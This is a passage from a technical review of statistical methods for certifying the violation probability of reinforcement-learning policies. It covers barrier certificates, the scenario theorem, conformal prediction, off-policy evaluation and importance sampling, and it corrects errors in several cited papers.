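The agent in Prashant and Easwaran's experiments sees images of the simulation, which have far too many pixels for a linear barrier. They therefore train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a point in the "latent space", and the decoder turns points back into images. Similar states tend to map to nearby points. Both barriers are linear functions on this space.

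The first barrier marks a cautious region with a tolerated violation probability ε₁, and the second marks a less cautious region with a larger tolerated probability ε₂. Prashant and Easwaran treat ε₁ and ε₂ as lower and upper bounds on the policy's violation probability, and call states inside the second region but outside the first "tentatively unsafe".

The method then retrains the policy with a focus on these states. If the simulator can start in any state, an expert can decode points from the gap and start runs there. Otherwise, the method searches the recorded runs for those that passed near the gap and starts new training runs from their initial states. This second option requires neither knowledge of the transition probabilities nor a simulator that can start in any state.

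They tested this on two standard tasks, Ant (a simulated four-legged robot) and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), with N = 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001. The first phase trained a policy for 100,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The resulting bounds were 0.11 and 0.41 on Ant and 0.21 and 0.48 on CartPole. A second phase of 100,000 episodes used either their method or one of six alternatives. CoDE, Genetic Curriculum and Curriculum Adversarial Training are earlier methods that also generate training scenarios.

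| Second phase | Ant: ε₁ and ε₂ | Ant: reward | CartPole: ε₁ and ε₂ | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prashant and Easwaran | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.96 |
| More PPO | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21, 0.43 | 0.91 |
| PPO with extra random actions | 0.22, 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.19, 0.52 | 0.83 |
| PPO with noisy transitions | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.62 |
| CoDE | 0.08, 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.97 |
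| Genetic Curriculum | 0.14, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06, 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | 0.09, 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10, 0.19 | 0.95 |

Their method has the lowest upper bound on both tasks, with little or no loss of reward. Curriculum Adversarial Training comes close. The figures are averages over several random seeds with no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be noise. An upper bound of 0.15 is also far too high for a policy to be considered safe.

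Most of the first-phase gap between ε₁ and ε₂ on Ant and CartPole comes from something other than sampling error. The gap is 30 percentage points on Ant and 27 on CartPole. An ordinary two-sided Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, computed from 1,000 labelled runs with δ = 0.001, is at most about 10.5 points wide for any policy.

It is hard to tell which counts produced the bounds of 0.11 and 0.41. Each bound comes from a formula applied to the number of runs that break the corresponding barrier's constraint. The first barrier's constraint is that a run is safe and the second's is that it is unsafe, so the two counts from the same 1,000 runs should add up to 1,000. If the second count is instead the number of unsafe runs, as one line of the algorithm suggests, the two counts should be equal. The bounds imply counts of at most about 77 and 341, which are not equal and do not add up to 1,000.

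### An error in the printed guarantee

Prashant and Easwaran state the scenario theorem correctly as their Theorem 5. They compute the bounds from a shortcut, Corollary 6, which they present as a consequence of it:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(k+m-1+\sqrt{2(k+m-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

With no violations (k = 0) and one parameter (m = 1), every term is zero, so the corollary gives ε = 0. It would mean that 1,000 safe runs, or even one, prove that a policy never breaks the rule. For the same case with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, Theorem 5 requires

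$$\varepsilon \ge 1-0.001^{1/1000}\approx 0.0069$$

The corollary as printed is false. A policy that violates the rule on average once in a thousand runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs safely. The corollary would then certify it as perfectly safe, so the chance of a false certificate is 37% instead of the stated 0.1%.

A linear barrier has at least two parameters, a weight and a constant, but the corollary also fails with two parameters. With no violations, the corollary gives 0.0047, while the theorem requires 0.0092.

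The shorter version that Prashant and Easwaran published at the AAMAS conference in May 2026 prints the same formula, as Corollary 3, with the same results. It credits the formula to PAS and to Xue and colleagues. The formula in PAS is different, however:

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(k+\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}+\sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac{1}{\delta}+2k\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

With no violations, this gives 0.0138, which is about twice what a single parameter requires, but it is valid. The 2026 formula omits the logarithm outside the square root and the squared logarithm inside it.

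The missing terms matter most when violations are rare, which is also when an accurate bound is most important for verification. They matter less at the reported values, where restoring them would raise the value for Ant from 0.11 to about 0.12.

Both shortcuts also omit the factor that accounts for choosing which runs to discard, and this omission can matter more. If the latent space had 32 dimensions, the barrier would have 33 parameters, and the theorem would require about 0.19 instead of 0.11. The effect is smaller for PAS because its barriers have at most five parameters. With five parameters and 100 of 10,000 runs discarded, its formula gives 0.016, while the theorem requires 0.019.

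### Whether the trained barriers meet the theorem's conditions

Even with the correct formula, the scenario theorem does not justify the regions that these two methods mark. The theorem bounds the probability that a new sample violates the constraint, so the constraint has to express what the certificate is supposed to guarantee.

In Prashant and Easwaran's program, the constraint for each run is that the run was safe, and the barrier's parameters do not appear in it. Whether a run satisfies the constraint therefore does not depend on the barrier, and ε would be the same if the barrier were chosen at random. In PAS, the constraint does depend on the barrier, because only the cost of states inside the region counts. But the method first removes every run whose total cost is too high. The remaining runs satisfy the constraint for any region, since the cost of part of a run cannot exceed the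 run's total cost. The reported bound again depends only on N, k and δ.

A barrier is useful only if runs stay inside the region. Both methods put this requirement in the objective instead of the constraint, and the theorem gives no guarantee about an objective. Moving it into the constraint would not be enough, because "if this state is inside, the next one must be too" is not a convex condition on the parameters.

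Neither optimization program has a best solution, because both maximize the lowest barrier score, and increasing the constant term raises every score without limit. PAS stops adjusting once no recorded transition leaves the region. In Prashant and Easwaran's printed algorithm, every update adds the learning rate of 0.01 to the constant term, so the updates never converge. The algorithm also raises the highest score among the next states, although the program maximizes the lowest.

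Despite these problems, the failure rate can still be bounded without a barrier. The policy is fixed before the N runs, so a Clopper-Pearson bound computed from the share of unsafe runs is valid and usually tighter than either shortcut. The regions may still be informative, and the retraining results suggest that the gap between them contains useful practice states. But the theorem does not show that a state inside the cautious region is safe.

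Testing on fresh runs would fix this. The verifier would freeze the encoder and the barrier, then count a new run as a failure if it enters the region and later leaves it or breaks the safety rule. The resulting bound would apply to the region itself, however training produced it.

### One-step guarantees

Wu and colleagues take a narrower target. They consider systems whose dynamics and random disturbances are both unknown, and ask only whether the system will still be in the safe set one step from now. In their view, guarantees over a longer horizon that hold across the state space are generally infeasible for such systems. Earlier data-driven methods offer them only with prior knowledge, typically a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the system's response can change between neighbouring states. Without some such limit, a few dangerous states can hide between any finite set of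 samples. (This does not affect bounds from whole runs, which concern a random start and make no claim about every state.)

Their guarantee has three numbers. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set have at least a 1 − α₂ chance of remaining in the set at the next step. The basic method draws states at random from the safe set, observes one transition from each, and fits a barrier by linear programming. With m coefficients, it requires

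$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}+m+1\right)$$

For α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, δ = 0.000001 and four coefficients, the number of transitions is 15,053. Solving the program took 0.2 seconds, and the method certified five of nine test systems.

The barrier is unnecessary in this version. Setting all the coefficients to zero satisfies every constraint if every sampled transition stays in the safe set, and no choice of coefficients satisfies them all if any transition leaves. The method therefore accepts exactly when no sampled transition leaves the set, and the zero-violation bound gives the same guarantee from 5,520 transitions. If none of them leaves, the bound puts the probability that a random transition leaves at no more than 0.0025. At most 5% of states can then have more than a 5% chance of leaving, because otherwise the probability would exceed 0.0025.

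A second version, with a stochastic barrier, does use its certificate to give each state s its own bound, 1 − λ − h(s), on the probability of staying safe. But it has to estimate an average at every sampled state, so the verifier must be able to restart the system many times from each one. The simplest example used 3,764 states with 1,357 transitions each, or 5.1 million transitions in all. The resulting one-step safety probability was about 0.99 throughout the safe set.

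Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at every step while the system runs, but accept that this does not make every trajectory safe. Even if every state the system visits is one of the good ones, the chance of staying safe falls quickly as the horizon grows. A 95% chance at each step becomes 36% over 20 steps and 0.6% over 100. Reaching 99% over 20 steps would require an α₂ of about 0.0005, which takes about 1.5 million transitions by their formula. Labelling whole 20-step runs instead gives a 1% bound on the chance of an unsafe run, at the same confidence, from 1,375 runs.

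The best case is not guaranteed either, because α₁ is a share of the safe set's volume, and a policy may spend most of its time in a small part of that set. Suppose every state in 96% of the safe set moves into the other 4%, and every state in that 4% leaves the set at the next step. The guarantee then holds with α₁ = 0.05, yet every run becomes unsafe within two steps. Wu and colleagues reply, correctly, that their guarantee describes states and is independent of how often the system visits them. Converting it into a failure rate for runs therefore requires further information.

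They also found an error in a 2020 theorem that two of them had co-written. The theorem used the same samples for two nested guarantees, so the second was not independent of the first. This error and Corollary 6 are both reasons to recompute such bounds before relying on them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the other main tool for turning samples into a guarantee about a new case. In the common version, split conformal prediction, the verifier keeps a set of calibration runs separate from the training data and scores each run, for example by its largest lean. To find a threshold that a new run will exceed with probability at most α, the verifier sorts the n scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, that is the 901st smallest. A new run's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scores, so it exceeds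 the threshold at most 10% of the time. This holds for any distribution and any scoring rule fixed in advance, including a neural network.

The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true share above the threshold can be higher for a particular set, so a verifier who wants 99.9% confidence can only claim that it is at most about 13%. *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2024) proved that split conformal prediction reduces to a form of scenario optimization. If k of N sampled states are unsafe, both methods give the same Beta distribution for the safe share and the same Clopper-Pearson bound.

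Lin and Bansal used this to check neural networks that estimate which starting states are safe. They knew the equations of motion, so they could simulate the outcome from any state. In one task, three vehicles had to avoid each other. Of 3,684,118 states the network had marked as safe, 731 led to a collision. This implies, with 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the marked set is safe. The number of weights in the network does not weaken this bound, because training had ended before the test.

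Lin and Bansal's earlier method could certify only regions with no observed failures. Allowing a few failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but made the certified region 45% larger. Choosing the region after seeing the samples would normally require a correction. They set δ to 10⁻¹⁶ for these comparisons, so even a million candidate regions would leave a negligible chance of error.

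Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, extend the idea to unknown dynamics with a method called conformal safety analysis. It learns a model of the dynamics, so it is not model-free in the strict sense. The model predicts the path from a given start for K steps. Conformal prediction on 1,000 calibration runs then gives a margin of error around each predicted state, wide enough that the real path stays within the margins with probability 90%. For 2,000 new starting states, the method checks whether the predicted path, with its margins, avoids every unsafe state. If a share v of them passes, the policy's probability of staying safe for K steps is, according to their theorem, at least

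$$\left(v-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Ma and colleagues also train policies to do well on this check. They compared their method with five earlier ones in seven settings. On CartPole, none of the earlier methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while their policy kept a high verified probability through at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). Two earlier methods matched theirs on drone control, but only because the drones had learned to stay in place and earned almost no reward.

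With their settings of α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, the formula gives at most 0.83, even if every starting state passes. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs contained a violation, labelling each run safe or unsafe would show directly, at 95% confidence, that the policy is safe with probability at least 0.997. Unlike this direct test, the conformal check gives a verdict for each starting state. Raising the 0.83 cap would require a smaller α, which widens the margins and makes the check harder to pass.

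The theorem also assumes 90% coverage for every starting state, but split conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. The error this can cause is largest when few states pass. Suppose 20% pass, and the real path leaves the margins for half of those states and no others. Coverage is still 90% overall, but the check has shown only 10% of starting states to be safe, not the 18% found by multiplying 20% by 0.9. Subtracting α from v, instead of multiplying v by 1 − α, gives the correct 10%.

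## Estimates from another policy's data and from simulated rare failures

Running a policy many times to see how often it fails can be too dangerous or too slow. An untested driving policy might crash, and certifying that the violation probability is below one in a million takes about three million safe runs. The verifier can instead use runs from a different distribution, such as an older policy's logs or a simulator with rougher conditions, and correct for the difference.

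### Likelihood ratios

Suppose the logs come from a behaviour policy b, and the verifier wants the violation probability of a new policy π. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by the trajectory's probability under b gives

$$p=\sum_{\tau\ \text{unsafe}}P_\pi(\tau)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{unsafe}}P_b(\tau)\,w(\tau),\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}$$

The likelihood ratio w(τ), also called the importance weight, is how many times as often the new policy would produce the trajectory τ as the logging policy would. Importance sampling estimates p by adding up the weights of the unsafe logged runs and dividing by the total number of runs.

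Both probabilities depend on the unknown transition probabilities, but they contain the same starting factor and the same transition factors, which cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\mu(s_0)\prod_t b(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Only the action probabilities remain, and the verifier can read those from the two policies. The method is therefore model-free in the strict sense.

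Suppose a robot chooses between a fast and a slow gait at every step. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the new one picks the fast gait with probability 0.6. Each fast step multiplies a run's weight by 1.2, and each slow step multiplies it by 0.8. A logged run with 14 fast steps and 6 slow ones has a weight of about 3.4, so a fall in that run counts as about 3.4 falls.

The cancellation requires the environment to be the same for both policies. The old policy must also sometimes take every action that the new one might take. If it never used the fast gait on stairs, the logs contain no falls from doing so, and the estimate therefore omits the risk of such falls.

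The average weight over runs of the old policy is always 1, but the variance grows exponentially with the horizon. In the example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04 per step, so the variance after H steps is 1.04^H − 1. If the new policy always uses the fast gait, the factor is 2.

| Steps | Variance, fast gait 60% of the time | Largest possible weight, fast gait 60% of the time | Variance, fast gait always |
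|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 6.2 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 38 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 49.5 | 83 million | about 10³⁰ |

If the policy being evaluated chooses the fast gait 60% of the time, the median weight after 100 steps is only 0.13, and a few very heavy runs bring the average up to 1. A log that misses those runs gives too low an estimate. If the policy always chooses the fast gait, only one logged run in a million has a non-zero weight after 20 steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same problem for logs from a uniformly random policy. The number of runs needed to evaluate even a single policy contains a term C^H, where C bounds the ratio of the action probabilities at one step.

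### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation means evaluating one policy using data from another. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an early method that gives a lower confidence bound on the evaluated policy's average return, not just an estimate of it. Each run's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

One test used a simplified task of driving a car up a hill in 20 steps, with 100,000 logged runs. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. Standard inequalities depend on the largest possible value, so Hoeffding's gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative.

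Their solution is to cap each weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They choose c using one twentieth of the runs and compute the bound from the rest. In the car example, the best threshold was around 100, and the 95% lower bound was 0.154, compared with an observed average of 0.191.

The verifier should give each safe run a return of 1 and each unsafe run a return of 0. A lower bound on the average return is then a lower bound on the probability of a safe run. Applying the cap directly to violations would be unsafe, because it would lower the estimated violation probability. Thomas and colleagues prove that actions missing from the logs can only lower the expected weighted return, so scoring safe runs as 1 also protects against them.

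Verifying a low violation probability this way takes a lot of data. Even if the new gait policy never violates the rule, the weights vary, so by a normal approximation a verifier needs about 32,000 logged runs of 20 steps to show that p is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Testing the new policy directly would take 299 runs. In the car example, the bound was 0.037 below the observed average. With a gap of that size, even a perfectly safe policy would get an upper bound of 3.7% on its violation probability.

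The method is better suited to showing that one policy earns more reward than another. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on a simulator of online advertising, built from data on a large company's website. From two million logged visits, they showed with 95% confidence that a new policy would get more clicks than the old one. The site has several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting that much data would take days.

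Later researchers have mostly tried to narrow the intervals. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance weights with a learned prediction of the return, so the weights only have to correct the prediction's errors. It also notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) states that a tight bound of the 2015 kind can require up to ten million trajectories.

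*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts current interval methods into four groups: those that learn a model of the environment, those that learn the policy's value directly, those that use importance weights, and those that combine the last two, such as the doubly robust method. Many of these methods produce Wald intervals, which are unreliable when violations are rare. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes intervals that are valid for finite samples under some regularity conditions. *PERRY* (2025) constructs intervals from both real and synthetic data. This could help when logs are short, but synthetic runs can't reveal a hazard absent from both the logs and the generator.

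### SPoRt: a bound before the first run

Cloete and colleagues use the likelihood ratio in a simpler way in their method SPoRt. Instead of weighting each run, they limit how large the ratio can get. Suppose the new policy's probability (or density) for any action in any state is at most α times the base policy's. Over T steps, no trajectory can then be more than α^T times as likely as before. Adding up the unsafe trajectories gives

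$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}}=\varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}$$

where ε_base is an upper bound on the base policy's violation probability and ε_task is the resulting bound for the new policy, which they call the task policy.

For the two gaits, α is 1.2, and α²⁰ is about 38. A log of 11,500 runs without a violation would therefore be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the new policy's violation probability is at most 0.01. Estimating the probability of a safe run instead requires 32,000 runs, about three times as many, because the random spread of the weights among safe runs affects that estimate.

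The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. Cloete and colleagues first ran the base policy about 10,000 times. These runs gave a Clopper-Pearson bound of ε_base = 0.009 at δ = 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to about 45 violations in the runs.

To enforce the cap, they replace the task policy's action distribution at each step with the closest one that satisfies it. Both distributions are normal, and the replacement must have a smaller spread than the base policy's, because otherwise the ratio of the two densities would exceed any limit for extreme actions. They also modified the training algorithm PPO to run the capped policy during training, so the bound covers the training runs too.

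With T = 21, the bound grows quickly.

| Cap α | α²¹ | Bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 0.025 |
| 1.12 | 10.8 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 108 | 0.98 |

At α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0, a 2% gain in speed, but the guaranteed bound on violations rose from 0.9% to about 10%. Beyond about α = 1.25, the bound is useless.

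Cloete and colleagues also tested the new policies directly, with 1,000 runs at each value of α. The upper bounds stayed near 0.025 for α from 1 to 1.25. With training under the cap, they stayed there even at α = 100, where the average time fell to about 12 steps. These bounds are higher than ε_base at α = 1 only because they come from fewer runs. With δ = 10⁻⁷, 1,000 runs can't give a bound below 0.016, even if all of them are safe.

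The formula is so pessimistic because it applies the largest one-step ratio at every step. The theorem also covers changes in the environment, such as a change in the slipping robot's chance of slipping. If that chance doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the largest one-step ratio is 2, and the formula multiplies the violation probability by 2²⁰, or about a million. The true probability only rises from 1.87% to 3.67%, since most falls involve a single slip.

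With a longer horizon, the policy can change very little. With ε_base = 0.009 and 100 steps, the bound reaches 1 at α = 1.048. Cloete and colleagues reduced the control frequency tenfold and shortened the maximum episode to keep T small. They say that SPoRt is unsuitable for long horizons.

Still, the bound gives a limit on the risk before anyone has run the new policy, which direct testing cannot do. It also covers all policies within the cap at once, so a team can train and compare any number of them without dividing δ among them, provided the environment stays the same. The team could sensibly use the bound to decide whether a first round of tests is acceptably safe, then rely on those tests for a tighter bound.

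### Temporal-difference estimates

Off-policy evaluation with whole trajectories multiplies ratios over the entire run. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by updating its estimate after each transition. It estimates the same solution as the backward recursion, but uses the one next state that occurred instead of the average over next states.

Let S(x) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a target state, starting from x. After a transition from x to y, the update is

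$$S(x)\leftarrow S(x)+\kappa\,\bigl[c+S(y)-S(x)\bigr]$$

where κ is a small learning rate, c is 1 if y is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and S is fixed at 0 for unsafe and target states, where the run ends.

In the charging-dock example, the true risk of a fall is 0.091 from steady and 0.182 from slipping. If the current estimates equal these values and κ is 0.1, a recovery from slipping lowers the slipping estimate by 0.009 to 0.173, and a fall raises it by 0.082 to 0.264. Recovery is nine times as likely as a fall, so the changes cancel on average. If the estimate were too low, the updates would raise it on average. The method never estimates a transition probability, so it is model-free in the strict sense.

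Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023), in *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, use this to assess a policy that may be too dangerous to run. They assume that the verifier knows which states are close to danger and has a safer baseline policy for them. The system follows the policy under test everywhere else and switches to the baseline in those states. There, the update also includes a likelihood ratio:

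$$S(x)\leftarrow S(x)+\kappa\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{b(a\mid x)}\,\bigl[c+S(y)-S(x)\bigr]$$

Each update uses only one ratio, because S(y) already summarises the rest of the run. In the example, the baseline takes the risky action 4% of the time and the policy under test takes it half the time, so the ratio is 12.5 for the risky action and 0.52 for the other.

Despite the paper's title, the method allows some violations, because a baseline that never took the risky action would produce no data about it. "Safe" means that the violation probability from each state is at most p, a property called p-safety, and the example sets p to 0.1. The true values that Mazumdar and colleagues list imply that roughly 640,000 of the 10 million training episodes would have reached an unsafe state.

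For the policy under test, the final estimates were all within about 0.006 of the true values, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.79. The estimates for the policy that the system followed were worse. Seven of the eight were too low, including an estimate of 0.0155 for a state where the true value was 0.0314. About 1.25 million episodes started in that state, so counting how many ended in an unsafe state should have given an estimate within 0.0005 of the true value.

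The 2023 method's estimates converge to the true values after infinitely many updates, but it has no finite-sample guarantee, so the user doesn't know how far off they are at any given time. The convergence proof requires the learning rates to shrink but have an infinite sum. The schedule printed for the example doesn't meet this condition because it divides the rate by a number above 1 after every episode in the second half of training. If this continued indefinitely, the sum would be finite and learning would effectively stop.

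Later work by the same three researchers provides a guarantee but uses a different kind of method. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024), they train policies by linear programming and show that these policies are p-safe with high confidence. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) proves that the policies its algorithm computes are p-safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The algorithm is model-based in the strict sense because it counts transitions, puts a confidence interval around each estimated probability, and chooses a policy whose estimated risk plus a safety margin is at most p.

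The 2026 guarantee also requires a known upper limit on the length of a run and a sufficiently safe action in every state near danger. Its safety margin can be large. For example, with five states, two actions, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, an action might have two outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. After 10,000 observations of that action, the margin still adds about 0.31 to the estimated risk for each time a run is expected to use it. That is workable for the limit of p = 0.5 in the paper's example, but too large for a limit of 0.01.

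### Rare failures in a simulator

In a simulator, the verifier can usually run the actual policy without danger, but failures are too rare to estimate their probability well. The verifier therefore changes the random disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise, so that failures happen more often. It then weights each failure by the probability of its disturbances under normal conditions divided by their probability in the modified simulation.

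Suppose the robot now slips with probability 0.0001 per step, so that its true violation probability over 20 steps is about 0.00019. Estimating this with a standard error of 10% would take about 530,000 ordinary runs. If the verifier raises the chance of a slip to 0.05 in the simulator, the robot falls in 8.7% of runs. Each slip multiplies a run's weight by 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002, and each steady step multiplies it by about 1.05. A fall after a single slip therefore counts as between 0.002 and 0.005 of a fall. With these weights, about 1,600 runs give the same accuracy, which is less than 1/300 of the ordinary number.

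Here the verifier has changed the environment instead of the policy, so the environment's factors no longer cancel, and computing the weight requires knowing the chance of a slip under normal conditions. In a simulator, the verifier usually knows the noise distribution because a programmer wrote it, and the rest of the simulator can remain a black box. The method is therefore only partly model-free, and the result holds in the real world only if the noise model is realistic. On a physical robot, the verifier typically neither knows nor controls the distribution of the disturbances.

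Another danger is that the new distribution neglects one kind of failure. Suppose the robot's motor can also seize, which makes it fall, with a probability of 0.00001 per step. The true violation probability is then about 0.00039, twice as high. The verifier, who made only slips more common, has nearly a three in four chance of seeing no seizure in 1,600 runs. In that case, the estimate is about half the true value, and nothing in the data shows the problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language-model outputs, calls this under-coverage. If a simulation makes a failure much rarer than normal, the few that do appear have very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable.

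Much recent work is therefore about finding sampling distributions that cover all the ways to fail. A failure may result from a long sequence of disturbances, so the distribution can have many dimensions. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) fits a mixture of simpler distributions to such sequences and tests it on a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that reversibly transforms simple noise into a complicated distribution. Sampling in the space of the noise wastes fewer runs on the harmless region between separate kinds of failure.

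*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several normalizing flows and pushes them apart so that they don't all converge on the same failure. The method needs a score for how close each run came to failing and learns from these scores in stages, without needing examples of failures or the number of failure types in advance.

Splitting also uses such a score, but does not change the disturbances. Suppose a robot falls once in 10,000 runs, and its lean has to pass 5, 10 and 15 degrees before it falls. Suppose also that one run in ten reaches 5 degrees, one in ten of those reaches 10 degrees, and so on. The verifier estimates each fraction separately. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the simulator saves the state, then starts new runs from the saved states with fresh random disturbances. The estimated violation probability is the product of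 the four fractions.

With 1,000 runs at each of the four stages, the standard error is about 19% of the true value if the restarted runs are roughly independent. Direct simulation would need about 280,000 full runs for the same accuracy. Splitting is strictly model-free because each continuation follows the normal dynamics, so it requires no densities. But it needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and it doesn't help with failures that come without warning, such as the seized motor.

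### Learned failure predictors

Sometimes the only signal from a run is whether it failed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Fitting a useful sampling distribution to its failures would have taken far more episodes than training it did.

They instead trained a neural network to predict failures from the starting conditions, using data from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. This assumes that the same starting conditions are difficult for both the early agent and the finished one. The predictor can be far off about how often the finished agent fails, as long as it ranks the starting conditions well by risk of failure.

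To estimate the violation probability, their method draws random starts and accepts each with probability √f, where f is the start's predicted failure probability. For example, it accepts a start with f = 0.01 one time in ten. It runs the policy only from accepted starts and weights each failure by c/√f, estimating the constant c by averaging √f over many random starts. Accepting starts with probability √f minimises the variance of the estimate when f is accurate and the same start can lead to either a failure or a safe run.

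This version needs samples of the starting conditions but not their density, because the density cancels when the method accepts or rejects starts drawn from their usual distribution. The version is therefore an exception to the rule that the verifier must know the density of whatever the simulation changes. However, the verifier must be able to see each start and reject it before running the policy.

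Uesato and colleagues tested both finding a first failure and estimating the failure rate. The table gives the number of episodes for each task. The figures for a first failure are medians over five agents. An estimate counts as successful if it is within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: first failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
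| Driving: failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid: first failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Humanoid: failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in episodes because the predictor takes time to train. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a first failure. With the predictor, it took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, so the whole process was 61 times faster.

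They also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the agents had never failed, so those tests could not rank the 36. The predictor-based method selected an agent more than three times as robust.

Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against up to 20 million ordinary episodes, which a user of the method would not have. If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous starts as safe, the method rarely runs them and will often underestimate the violation probability. To guard against inefficiency, they suggest running random testing in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but does not help when the missed failures are too rare for random testing to find.

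### Searching for a failure and bounding its probability

Finding a failure takes much less sampling than estimating how often failures happen, because a search only has to find one failure, whereas an estimate has to account for all of them. For the humanoid, sampling fell 3,100-fold for finding a failure and 34-fold for estimating the rate. A failure found by search helps an engineer fix the policy and proves that the policy violates a requirement never to fail. But the failure rate during a search is not the violation probability. The humanoid failed about once in 33 episodes under the search and once in 110,000 in normal operation.

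A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the violation probability, because it may miss the conditions that cause failures however many runs it uses. One search method that Uesato and colleagues tested restarts the agent from conditions that caused failures during training. For one humanoid agent, this method tried all of those conditions without finding a failure, because the agent had learned to handle them. Random testing still found failures from other starting conditions.

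Importance sampling has a related limit. Suppose a verifier divides all starting conditions into 1,000 groups, each with a probability of 0.001 in normal operation. At least one group gets no more than a thousandth of the simulated runs, no matter how the verifier distributes them, and the policy might fail only in that group. Without knowledge that rules this out, certifying p ≤ 0.001 from runs with no failures takes at least about as many runs as direct sampling, which needs 2,995 at 95% confidence. The 14-fold and 300-fold reductions in runs apply to estimates, and they depend on a sampling distribution that covers the important failures.

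*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with a PAC bound. It uses a learned model to find starting states that are likely to fail, then samples from a mixture of those states and the ordinary distribution of starting states. Including the ordinary distribution limits the weights. If it makes up a tenth of the mixture, for example, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents a failure the model missed from having a very large weight, but it doesn't make that failure easier to find. If no run fails with this mixture, the only bound that follows without further assumptions is ten times as high as the bound from the same number of ordinary runs.

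## How the bounds perform in simulators and on public roads

When a simulator is fast and the acceptable failure rate is a few percent, a verifier can skip importance sampling and run the policy thousands of times. *CORE-RL*, published in October 2026, turns this into an acceptance test for buyers, such as a telecom operator that might buy a policy to control its antennas and see only the action it returns for each observation.

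### Twelve policies under test

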